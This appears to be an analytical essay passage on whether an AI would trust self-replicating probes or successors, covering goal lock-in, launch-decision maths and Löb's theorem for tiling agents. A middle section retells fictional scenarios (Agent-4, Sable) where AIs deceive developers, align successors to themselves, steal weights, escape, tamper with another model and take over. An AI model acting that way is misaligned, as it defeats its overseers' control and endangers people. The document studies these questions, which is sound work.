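A parent AI might avoid the problem by sending machines whose goals cannot drift. This idea came up in a discussion of a different explanation of the Fermi paradox. Raiden (2016) suggested in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* that most badly built AIs might be unstable. For example, an AI's goal might contradict itself or change whenever the AI examined it. Such an AI could become powerful enough to destroy its civilization and then itself, leaving nothing for anyone to observe. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, replied in a comment that before failing, the AI could build von Neumann probes that do not evolve. These probes would not suffer the philosophical crisis that had ruined their maker, and would go on consuming the universe.

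A cautious AI could use the same method. The probes might be too simple to form goals of their own, like von Neumann's self-copying box on its grid. Or they might be fairly capable machines that use Ellery's proposed read-only control system, with error-correcting codes to protect it from copying errors.

Very primitive machines might be enough to fill the Galaxy. Turchin also imagined nanobots that can copy themselves in space but cannot fly to another star. They would move at random from comet to comet, and he guessed that they would still colonize the Galaxy in about a billion years, roughly a tenth of its age.

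Raiden doubted that most AIs would need non-evolving probes, since an AI could lead the expansion itself. Raiden also thought that any probe able to colonize the universe would need enough intelligence to risk falling into the same trap as its parent. This second claim depends on whether colonization requires anything a simple probe could not do.

Such a probe could deal only with situations its builder had foreseen, or ones close enough to them. An unusual mix of minerals or a dense belt of debris might defeat it. But a failed probe is not a rival, and if it is programmed to shut down when conditions are too unfamiliar, its builder only loses the use of one star for a while. Replication makes up for such losses. If each probe builds ten offspring and eight fail, the number of working probes still doubles every generation.

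A bigger weakness is that anyone who captured one of these probes could study it, learn how all the others would respond to an attack, and take over the stars they had reached. This doesn't matter at lifeless stars, but against another expanding builder, the parent could lose everything the probes had gained. However, a captured simple probe would reveal much less about the parent than a captured copy of its mind.

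How useful simple probes are also depends on what the parent wants the resources for. A machine can turn an asteroid into paperclips by following fixed instructions, but original research, or a defense that can adapt to an enemy, requires a mind at the destination. A simple probe could carry the parent's mind as a file, build a computer and run the mind on it, but then the parent would again have to worry about what its copies might do. Raiden's objection is therefore strong for an AI whose goals require minds at other stars, and much weaker for one that only wants something made in bulk.

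Turchin found it implausible that 100,000 AIs could all have failed before building such probes. Raiden replied that the explanation only has to make the silence reasonably likely. Even that is demanding, because if the 100,000 cases were independent, an even chance that none launched probes would require each AI to have had less than about a 7-in-a-million chance of launching them. Simple probes make such low odds harder to believe, because they give even an AI that distrusts its copies a way to expand.

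### Keeping goals stable for millions of years

An expansion across the Galaxy would take a million years or more, so the parent also needs goals that can last that long. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

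Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later members interpret the founding documents to suit themselves. Digital minds need not die, and they can store complex values digitally, use error correction to keep those values intact, and hold copies in many places in case of a local disaster. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt it.

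This works only if someone first builds AIs that pursue the chosen values. The argument gives good reason to think that a solution to alignment could last, but it doesn't show that one exists. It applies most straightforwardly to an AI whose goals are separate from the rest of its mind, like a file it consults, because the AI can then learn anything without altering the file. If goals and knowledge are mixed together, a running copy can change as it learns, even if the original is perfectly preserved. An institution could still restart the original and ask it to judge what the later copies had become. The institution would also need enough power to resist outsiders.

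A superintelligence alone in its own solar system would meet that last requirement better than any human institution has, but its probes would be less secure. Intelligent action is one of the things that could end a lock-in, and each thinking copy at another star is another agent that might take such action. Minds on one planet can check each other within a fraction of a second, but at a distant star the only inspectors are those the probe brought or built. If they are copies of the mind they are checking, they will tend to miss the same faults.

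### Agent-4 and Sable

Two scenarios published in 2025 describe an AI that has to deal with this problem on Earth. They show what their authors find plausible, so neither is evidence of how hard successor alignment would be, but they are useful for laying out what an AI might do at each stage.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its model Agent-4 has learned to care about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats the principles its developers wrote for it as an annoyance. OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 to design the next model, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to align to itself. At first, like humans, Agent-4 knows little about how AI goals work and has only a few makeshift ways of changing them. It also has conflicting drives and cannot tell which of them are its real goals.

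Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, which comes to about 1.5 million years of research each month, while the company has perhaps ten human alignment researchers with access to the project. Agent-4 also puts off the question of what it really wants. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which can then work out the details of what it wants later. By November 2027, Agent-4 understands its own cognition well enough to create Agent-5 by rewriting much of itself as readable code. Agent-5 soon works out how to align its own successor.

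The copies of Agent-4 do not compete with one another. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective tries to survive and grow. Kokotajlo and colleagues thus assume a kind of self that makes copying relatively safe. They also assume that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed in colonizing space, since starting a few years later would reduce what it could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction.

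In the other scenario, the AI has to wait much longer before it can build a better version of itself. SuperSummary's study guide to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts the book's story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company Galvanic. When Sable tries to improve itself, it discovers that it has an alignment problem too. Further gradient descent would change its goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand while preserving them.

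Sable settles for other kinds of successor. It steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, and uses them to run an instance that coordinates the copies already working for Galvanic's customers. When Galvanic prepares a smaller model called Sable-mini, copies of Sable break in and replace its weights with "exactly the weights that Sable wants", according to the passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable also builds versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders", and uses a biomedical version to design a virus.

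Three years after its escape, Sable comes to understand its own thinking completely. It writes a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences, repeats the process, and rapidly becomes a superintelligence. It then turns the Earth and other planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes. Until that breakthrough, Sable mostly relies on copies and restricted machines, as a cautious parent AI might. Sable-mini is harder to explain, because if Sable can't preserve its goals in an improved version of itself, it might also have trouble preserving them in a smaller one.

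Yudkowsky and Soares made the story slow on purpose. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, a note on the book's website, they explain that they wanted events to be easy to follow, and that it would also have been "entirely plausible" for Sable to reach superintelligence easily. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book against a critical review, adds that they chose an AI with little ability to improve itself to show that their argument doesn't require a rapid leap in intelligence. Sable's difficulties therefore don't mean that they expect successor alignment to be hard. Agent-4's success also doesn't mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to be easy. They call much of their scenario guesswork, and in a footnote they give the possible difficulty of successor alignment as one reason a misaligned AI might try to escape before building its successor.

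In both stories, the AI learns to understand its own mind before it tries to expand into space. If events usually happen in that order, a parent AI would already know how to give its goals to a new design by the time it considered launching probes. But if training alone can produce a superintelligence that never learns to read its own goals, that AI would have to send exact copies or simple machines, or else not expand.

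## Decision models of when fear of a rival outweighs the gain from expanding

An AI that can't be certain its probes will stay loyal might launch them anyway if it stood to gain enough. The decision depends on how likely the probes are to turn against it, what they could then take, and how much it values the stars. The economist Joshua Gans modelled an AI that faces a similar choice on Earth and holds back. But he assumes betrayal is certain, and much of the AI's caution disappears if betrayal is only possible.

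### Gans's jungle economy

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts from a "jungle economy", which the economists Piccione and Rubinstein devised to describe a world where goods change hands through power instead of trade. Every agent has a strength, and a stronger agent can take everything that weaker ones own. Using power uses up no resources, and weaker agents cannot band together. Human strengths run from 0 to 1. An AI that wants to make paperclips begins with no resources and a strength of 0, but it can use resources to become stronger.

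The AI benefits from becoming stronger as long as the next person it could overpower owns more resources than the extra strength uses up. If this holds at every level of strength, the AI ends up stronger than every human and takes everything. Each step uses resources the AI has already taken, so the first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain the first step by supposing that the AI persuades people or trades services with them.

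He then makes two assumptions about self-improvement, A1 and A2. Under A1, an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, because specialists do better work. Under A2, gaining power takes an AI built for that purpose. The paperclip AI can therefore grow stronger only by switching on a successor whose goal is to gain power.

In Gans's definition, an agent that switches on an AI has a control problem when three conditions hold:

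- The agent and the new AI have different goals.
- The new AI wants more resources than its maker, and everyone no stronger than its maker, has between them.
- The new AI is stronger than its maker.

The new AI will then take everything its maker owns, even if that maker is itself an AI. The paperclip AI has no strength, so any successor that gathers power will overtake it. The successor will also spend all it seizes on gaining more power, so even a rule forcing it to hand over whatever it didn't need would produce no paperclips. The paperclip AI does better to leave the successor switched off and make a modest number of paperclips from resources it gets by trade.

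The superintelligence will still switch on a research AI, such as one that looks for ways to turn wood into metal. A research AI has no strength of its own, so its maker can withhold resources from it. The research AI won't switch on a power-seeking AI either, because it would then face the same danger its maker would face by switching one on.

A self-replicating probe doesn't fit neatly into either category. Lifeless stars belong to nobody, so the parent AI doesn't need to design the probe to overpower anyone. But the parent can't withhold resources from a probe that mines its own, and a fleet that held thousands of stars would probably be stronger than the parent, whatever the fleet was built for. The parent would then be safe only if the fleet shared its goals.

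### When the successor shares its maker's goal

If the successor wants exactly what its maker wants, there is no control problem, however strong the successor becomes. Gans rules this case out through A1, which gives every successor a specialized goal. Distance forces a parent AI to rely on other agents at other stars, but it doesn't require those agents to have different goals from the parent.

The model also makes goals harder to share than necessary, because each agent's payoff depends only on the resources it holds itself. This amounts to a self-referential goal, so even an exact copy would compete with the original.

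Gans considers a successor whose goal is to gather resources and give them to the paperclip AI that made it. Once it had done so, it ought to stop. But it could never be sure that its maker wouldn't need more, and switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would probably keep running and gathering power with resources its maker wanted for paperclips. This is a good reason to distrust a successor that has a task to finish. This problem matters less for a successor that wants paperclips as much as its maker does, since its maker wouldn't mind it continuing.

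Gans acknowledges that his result would not hold if an AI could rewrite itself as it learned and still commit itself to its original goals, because it would then have no reason to hold back from gaining power. He leaves it to AI researchers and philosophers to say whether an AI could do this. In a column for VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research, he makes the same concession about an AI that can "just do it" or can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence".

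His Digitopoly blog post about the paper, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), likewise argues that the AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control. But the paper's mathematics doesn't show that an AI would demand certainty. In the model, a power-seeking successor always betrays its maker, so the paperclip AI never has to decide how much risk to accept, as a parent AI would if its probes were likely but not certain to stay loyal.

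### A launch decision in numbers

The following calculation is an illustration, with numbers chosen to show what matters. Suppose that the home system is worth 1 to the parent AI and that a loyal fleet would add *G*. With probability *p*, the fleet becomes a rival and keeps the stars for itself. The rival then takes the home system with probability *d*. If the parent stays at home, it has 1. If it launches, it can expect

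(1 − *p*)(1 + *G*) + *p*(1 − *d*).

This is greater than 1, and the parent should launch, when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pd*.

A decision model can leave out the resources needed to launch probes because they are small compared with the potential gain. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium estimates that a probe could eventually harvest at least 10²⁵ times the energy used in its trip, and *Eternity in six hours* describes colonizing the entire reachable universe as a relatively simple task for a civilization that already spans a star system.

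The first case is an AI with linear value, for which twice as many resources are always twice as good. Let *G* be 10¹⁰, which corresponds to gaining ten billion stars as useful as its own, or about a tenth of the Galaxy. Let *d* be 1, so that a rival always takes the home system. The AI should then launch unless betrayal is nearly certain, with the chance of loyalty below about one in ten billion. Ten billion stars is also a low figure for an AI that can leave the Galaxy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in the part of the universe that anyone setting out from here could still affect. Probes limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of that, or between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars.

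An AI with bounded value reaches a different decision. It might want to protect one particular archive, or to compute an answer that needs little more than one star. Suppose the home system alone gives it 0.99, having everything gives it 1, and losing everything gives it 0. If launching creates a rival with probability *p*, and that rival would certainly take everything, including the home system, then launching is worth 1 − *p* and staying is worth 0.99. The AI therefore stays home if *p* is above 1 percent, because all the other stars together could add only 0.01.

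Both AIs can tolerate more risk if a rival is less likely to come back for the home system. The table shows the lowest chance of loyalty at which each should launch.

| Chance that a rival takes the home system | Linear value, *G* = 10¹⁰ | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 billion | 99% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 billion | 91% |
| 1% | 1 in a trillion | 50% |

Bostrom has argued that even an AI with a limited goal could want to expand into space. An AI told to make a million paperclips can never be quite sure that it has counted them correctly, and could use any amount of matter to keep checking. But it would gain so little from the extra resources that it shouldn't risk its home to get them. The case for caution is therefore much stronger for this kind of AI than for one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Nobody knows which kind a superintelligence is more likely to be.

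A single value of *p* also doesn't show how long the fleet has to stay loyal. If the whole fleet had a 0.01 percent chance of turning each year, its chance of staying loyal for a million years would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴, low enough to deter even the linear AI in the inequality. But the inequality assumes that a fleet that eventually turns is never useful. At that rate the parent could expect about 10,000 years of loyal service first, which it might consider well worthwhile.

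Impatience favors staying at home only if betrayal could do its damage well before the gains from expanding arrived. An AI that discounts the future by 3 percent a year, roughly as human investors might, would value resources that arrive in a thousand years at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of what they would be worth today, so ten billion stars arriving then would be worth less than a thousandth of its home system. But if a rival also needed a thousand years to return, the AI would discount the loss of its home from that date onward by the same factor, and the two discounts would cancel.

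Reflective Disequilibrium considers an outcome between loyalty and war, in which colonies show no special favor to whoever sent them and become new trading partners. The sender would gain less than it would from loyal colonies, but it would keep its home. This makes *d* zero in the inequality, so any chance of a loyal fleet is enough to justify launching.

### When a rival would be worse than nothing

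The models so far assign zero value to stars that a rival controls. This fits an AI that only wants paperclips, because a galaxy full of staples is worth no more to it than an empty one. But an AI that cared about preventing suffering might think it much better to leave the stars empty than to let a cruel successor have them.

Suppose that a rival's use of the stars would be *h* times as bad as loyal use would be good. Betrayal now costs *hG* as well as any loss at home, so the parent should launch when

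(1 − *p*)*G* > *p*(*d* + *hG*).

If *G* is large, this is almost the same as requiring *p* to be below 1/(1 + *h*). When the bad outcome is as bad as the good one is good, a 50 percent chance of betrayal is enough to deter the parent. When it is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. The number of stars no longer matters, because more stars make success better and failure worse in the same proportion. An AI with linear value can therefore have strong reasons for caution if it cares about the harm its successors might do as well as the good they might fail to do.

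This kind of AI can't protect itself by sending its probes far away, but one that only feared for its home system could. Ord calculates that, because space is expanding, a traveller moving at almost the speed of light could go at most about 8.2 billion light-years and still return. Only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe are that close. If a parent AI sent probes only to galaxies beyond this limit, descendants that turned against it there could never reach it, so *d* would be zero. It would still have to trust the probes not to stop or turn back on the way. It would also never receive anything from those galaxies, so the plan is only useful to an AI that cares about what exists in them rather than what it has itself.

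### Waiting for better odds

A parent AI can delay launching its probes and keep working on successor alignment until the probes are more trustworthy. But each year it waits, the accelerating expansion of space carries about three more galaxies permanently out of reach.

Three galaxies are a tiny share of the total. Ord finds that the affectable universe shrinks by only about one part in five billion a year. By waiting a million years, the parent would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, and by waiting a hundred million it would lose 2 percent. The loss becomes serious only with much longer delays, reaching a fifth of the galaxies after a billion years and four fifths after ten billion. These shares are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light.

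Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that this relative loss is what should matter to a civilization planning its future. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in five billion. For a linear AI with a 50 percent chance of betrayal, a million years of alignment research would be worthwhile if it reduced that chance below 49.99 percent. A billion years would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance below 37.5 percent.

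An AI that wanted only the Milky Way would lose even less by waiting, since gravity binds the Milky Way to its 54 neighbors in the Local Group. The AI would mainly lose the fuel that stars burn in the meantime, and less than 0.1 percent of the stars' mass ever leaves as starlight. The AI could still use most of that mass if it had a better way than stars do of getting energy from it.

These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord points out that astronomers can't yet exclude the alternatives. Under some, the expansion would eventually tear galaxies apart, so a patient AI might run out of time. Under others, the acceleration would stop, and the AI could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies.

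The parent AI should launch once further research no longer improves the odds enough to justify the delay. What it does if the research stalls depends on its values. A linear AI stuck at a 30 percent chance of betrayal would launch anyway, as long as it regarded a rival's use of the stars as no worse than leaving them empty. The bounded AI in the example would stay at home permanently if it were stuck at 5 percent. Caution therefore keeps an AI at home forever only if its values make modest risks intolerable and successor alignment remains unsolved however long it works on the problem.

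This kind of caution is therefore more likely to make an AI delay expansion than forgo it. The delay would have to last billions of years to explain an empty sky, and a linear AI would wait that long only if it expected a very large improvement in its odds.

### Other expanding civilizations

A superintelligence loses little by delaying expansion if nobody else wants the same stars. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that others probably do. In its model, civilizations that expand quickly soon fill the universe and prevent newcomers from arising in the space they hold. This would explain why humans have appeared so early in cosmic history, since no empty space would be left for them to appear in later. The paper estimates that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and that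 humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Each civilization would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, far fewer than the 20 billion a lone civilization could affect. This difference hardly changes the launch decision for a linear AI, because *G* would still be far above 10¹⁰.

The loss from waiting changes more. Suppose another civilization is approaching at the same speed the parent's probes would travel, and the two would meet in 200 million years if the parent launched now. Ignoring the expansion of space and assuming similar neighbors on all sides, the parent would lose about 0.75 percent of the volume it could otherwise claim if it delayed by a million years. If the meeting were 2 billion years away, it would lose about 0.08 percent. Both losses are larger than the 0.02 percent from cosmic expansion alone, but still small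 compared with what a million years of research might achieve. With the nearer neighbors, a delay of 100 million years would lose the parent more than half of its volume, and if it still had not launched after 400 million years, the neighbors would have reached it.

A civilization that sees a competitor might not have much time to respond. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) models two civilizations that expand at the same speed and keep whatever they reach first. The later one launches as soon as it sees the earlier one begin to expand, but the earlier one has been expanding the whole time that light was traveling. If they are three billion light-years apart, Olson's formula implies that the latecomer gets about 55 percent of the volume it could have had alone when both expand at 30 percent of light speed, 35 percent at half light speed,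 and 6 percent at 90 percent. Two such competitors, a right angle apart in the sky, would completely enclose the latecomer if all three expanded at more than about 76 percent of light speed.

Most of that loss happens before the latecomer sees anything, so an AI that fears fast competitors has a reason to hurry even when it sees none. The pressure would be greater if the competitor were nearby. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers two groups of the same species that race to settle the universe. If each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. An AI that shared its solar system with another might therefore feel unable to spend even a few years on alignment research.

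Sandberg also finds it effective to expand slowly nearby at first, then use the resources gained there to expand quickly over long distances. A cautious AI could also use the slow stage to learn something about its successors' loyalty, by watching how they behaved at the nearest stars before sending any farther. A report from four light-years away takes only four years to arrive, so the AI would lose little of its lead. However, a successor waiting for a better opportunity might behave well until the long-distance launch.

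Competition also makes staying at home less safe. Suppose the bounded AI has a 10 percent chance of losing its home to outsiders if it stays, and that a loyal fleet would remove this danger. Staying is then worth 0.891, so the AI should accept a chance of betrayal of up to about 11 percent, compared with 1 percent when it was alone.

Two builders may therefore each launch because they expect the other to. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes a similar choice facing two parties on Earth, each of which can start an AI improving itself. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it and an expected harm of *r* to both. If the harms add up, each party gains by starting when *r* is below 1, but if *r* is also above 1/2, both end up worse off than if neither had started. At *r* = 3/4, both start and each gets −1/2 instead of 0, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At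 *r* = 3/2, neither has a reason to start.

The outcome at *r* = 3/2 changes if the harms aren't additive, for instance because a single disaster would destroy everything. Each party should then hold back if the other does. But if the other starts anyway, holding back gives −3/2 and joining in gives −1/2. Conitzer compares the parties to neighbors in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived alone, but a neighbor who is certain the other will light them might as well enjoy some too.

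Conitzer thinks that people should be able to agree on the safer course, which builders around distant stars cannot do. If those builders were all like the bounded AI, they might still all stay home, each correctly expecting that nobody was coming. A single linear AI would break this arrangement because it would launch regardless of what the others did, and any builder that expected such an AI to exist would have a reason to launch first.

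## Proofs about whether an agent can trust its successor

A parent AI that rehearses missions before launch can test only the surprises it thinks of. A mathematical proof that its probes would serve its goals would cover every situation that fits the proof's assumptions, including ones the parent never imagined. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. They called this "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. But the simplest such agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

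### The Löbian obstacle

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can check every step of a proof. Suppose the parent AI uses a system *T*, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and acts only when it can prove in *T* that an action is safe, meaning that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a probe that follows the same rule in the same system. The parent doesn't know what the probe will find or do, so it has to reason about the rule:

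1. The probe will act only if it finds a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. So if the probe mines a certain moon, *T* proves that mining the moon is safe.
3. Whatever *T* proves is true.
4. So mining the moon is safe, and so is anything else the probe does.

Most people would accept this argument. But the parent has to prove each line in *T*, and it can't prove the third. Löb's theorem applies to any statement *P*:

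If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

So unless the parent can already prove *P*, it can't show that a proof of *P* would be trustworthy. To approve the probe, it would have to prove before launch that mining that moon is safe, and do the same for everything else the probe might ever do. Adding the third line to *T* as an axiom produces a stronger system that can show that *T*'s proofs are trustworthy but can't show the same of its own, so a parent that used it still couldn't approve a probe that reasons exactly as the parent does. If the parent instead added an axiom stating that all proofs in the enlarged system are trustworthy, including those that use the new axiom, the system would meet Löb's condition for every statement. It would then prove every statement, including that a disastrous action is safe.

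The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself. Assume that *T* proves "if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P* is true".

1. Choose *S* so that it is equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true". Gödel's methods make such sentences possible.
2. If *S* is provable, then *T* proves "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true". *T* also proves that *S* is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these make *P* provable.
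3. By the assumption, a provable *P* is true. So *T* has established that if *S* is provable, then *P* is true.
4. But that is what *S* states, so *T* has proved *S*.
5. *T* can now confirm that *S* is provable, and so it proves *P*.

These steps depend on very little arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle once agents can form sentences about themselves. Such a logic may assume that an agent knows that whatever it knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then "knows" every statement, including false ones. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem. Limiting an agent's time and memory isn't enough to avoid it, because a version of the theorem also holds for agents with those limits.

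The main problem with requiring a safety proof for every modification is that it excludes every successor that would reason as the parent AI does. In the online debate *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant suggested this rule, which would also reject some safe changes that can't be proved safe. The reply was that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that supported the work on tiling, had started there, and that losing those changes wasn't the difficulty, because a parent could easily do without a few safe designs.

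### A ladder of weaker systems

The parent can approve a probe that reasons in a weaker system than its own. Let *T*₀ be an ordinary formal system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the extra axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁ has this axiom about *T*₀, so it can approve a successor that uses *T*₀. That successor can't approve another agent that uses *T*₀. A parent that wants a lineage of 10,000 generations must therefore start with the 10,000th system above *T*₀. Each generation uses the next weaker system, and the last can't build any successors.

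This hardly limits filling the Galaxy. Ellery's probes need about two dozen generations, and 10,000 generations on Freitas's schedule would take five million years. The parent wouldn't have to store 10,000 separate axioms, since a short formula can describe the whole ladder, and a ladder with a trillion rungs would take little more space. Each generation can prove slightly less than the one before, but the lost theorems are mostly about formal systems, and a probe is unlikely to need them to design equipment such as a furnace.

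Self-modification could use up the ladder much faster. If a probe rewrote its own reasoning once a second and each new version had to step down a rung, 10,000 rungs would last less than three hours. The ladder also doesn't help a parent that wants its successors to reason in a stronger system than its own, because each step down leads to a weaker one.

When the ladder runs out, the probes stop reproducing, so the parent reaches fewer stars but doesn't create a rival. A parent that feared a runaway fleet might choose a short ladder on purpose, but this protects it only while the probes still follow the rule.

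### Chains without end

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff of an infinite sequence of agents. In both, each agent can prove that it should activate the next, yet no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

Parametric polymorphism, one method for building endless chains, uses a number κ whose value no agent ever learns. κ is roughly the number of rungs left on the ladder. Each agent accepts what its successor proves, but with κ reduced by one. Since κ never gets a particular value, every agent can run the same program, and no generation can tell that it is the last.

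If every probe in an endless line trusts its successor, the probes may never achieve their goal. Suppose the goal is for some probe in the line to make at least one paperclip. A probe proves that its successor will ensure this happens, so it builds the successor and makes no paperclip. Each successor reasons the same way, so no probe ever makes a paperclip, even though they all keep the original goal. Logicians who work on tiling call this the procrastination paradox.

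A participant in the online discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that an agent which discounts the future would probably avoid the problem, because endless delay would leave it worse off. The drawback is that such an agent must regard a long enough finite future as almost as good as an endless one. There are also purely logical remedies. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an online note on open problems, parametric polymorphism and an improved version of another construction both avoid the Löbian obstacle without permitting procrastination. The note still lists an agent's trust in its own reasoning as an unsolved problem.

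A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposed that the parent check only that the probe acts solely on safety proofs in *T* and will build only probes with the same restriction. The parent would no longer have to prove that everything these probes do is safe. No descendant could improve its basic logic, however, and the commenter wondered whether this was too severe a drawback. It would matter much less to an AI sending out a fixed design than to one trying to become more intelligent.

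### Approving a successor that one cannot predict

The obstacle arises only if the parent has to rely on the probe's judgment. If a simple probe follows a few thousand fixed rules, the parent may be able to prove directly what the probe will do in every situation its sensors can report. The parent then doesn't have to assume that the probe's proofs are sound, because the probe doesn't produce any.

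A parent can't work out in advance every decision that a more intelligent successor will make. If it could, it wouldn't need the successor's intelligence. It has to approve the successor based on general facts about how the successor chooses. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced their report on how an AI can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may far surpass it.

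*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to judge only the specific actions the second recommends, which is an easier problem. This is useless over long distances if the parent itself must approve each action. But a probe could carry a small, fixed controller that checks the recommendations of a more intelligent adviser. The probe would be safe only to the extent that the controller could recognize bad recommendations.

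Researchers are still finding small changes that restore an agent's trust in itself. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts provably safe successors. The program can't prove itself safe, but a slight change to the setup lets it regain self-trust.

Löb's theorem can even help copies that would otherwise compete. Imagine two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If a proof existed that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The copies can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both will cooperate. A parent and its copy with self-referential goals might avoid conflict this way. But each would need to know what program the other was running, and at interstellar distances that knowledge would be years out of date.

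### Reasoning with probabilities

An agent that reasons in probabilities doesn't need complete trust. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proposed a system that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself, though no real computer could run it.

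Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a more workable way to model uncertainty about mathematics. Philosophers often define rational beliefs as those that no bookmaker can exploit by offering a set of bets that is certain to lose the believer money. By that standard, anyone unsure of the trillionth digit of pi is irrational, because a bookmaker who had calculated it could always win. Logical induction requires only that a reasoner's beliefs not be easy to exploit, given how much computation the bets require. Such a reasoner can form sensible beliefs about its own beliefs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. However, the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to think.

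Demski and colleagues prove their results for updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, so under many decision theories it would refuse. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be one that pays on heads, because that policy is worth $45 on average. It might therefore rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. An updateless agent would pay without being rewritten, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

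In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, covering every situation it might face. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as outcomes depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision. A parent AI of this kind would decide before launch what every probe should do at every star.

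Another version decides separately in each situation, which is more realistic for distant probes but can lead to poor coordination. In an example from the paper, an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. Two probes that can't communicate could likewise end up with a second-best outcome, even though they have identical goals.

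For this version, the theorem assumes that such failures don't occur. It also requires that a modification change the response to only one situation and that the agent know which decision rule it follows. The most doubtful assumption is that the agent can judge how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also note that an agent can't learn by experience whether a permanent change was wise, because it never sees all the consequences. For the same reason, a parent AI can't learn from the first few generations of an endless lineage whether creating it was wise.

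A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-move assumption by allowing the agent's estimates to fall short, provided that the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns. This is more realistic, but the average can shrink to zero even if the agent makes one terrible mistake, which might be the launch itself.

Demski now asks when one logical inductor should trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training program MATS. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress by AI. This is closer to the parent's situation than his earlier work, because a parent and a copy that has spent centuries at another star would also have learned from different evidence.

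### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

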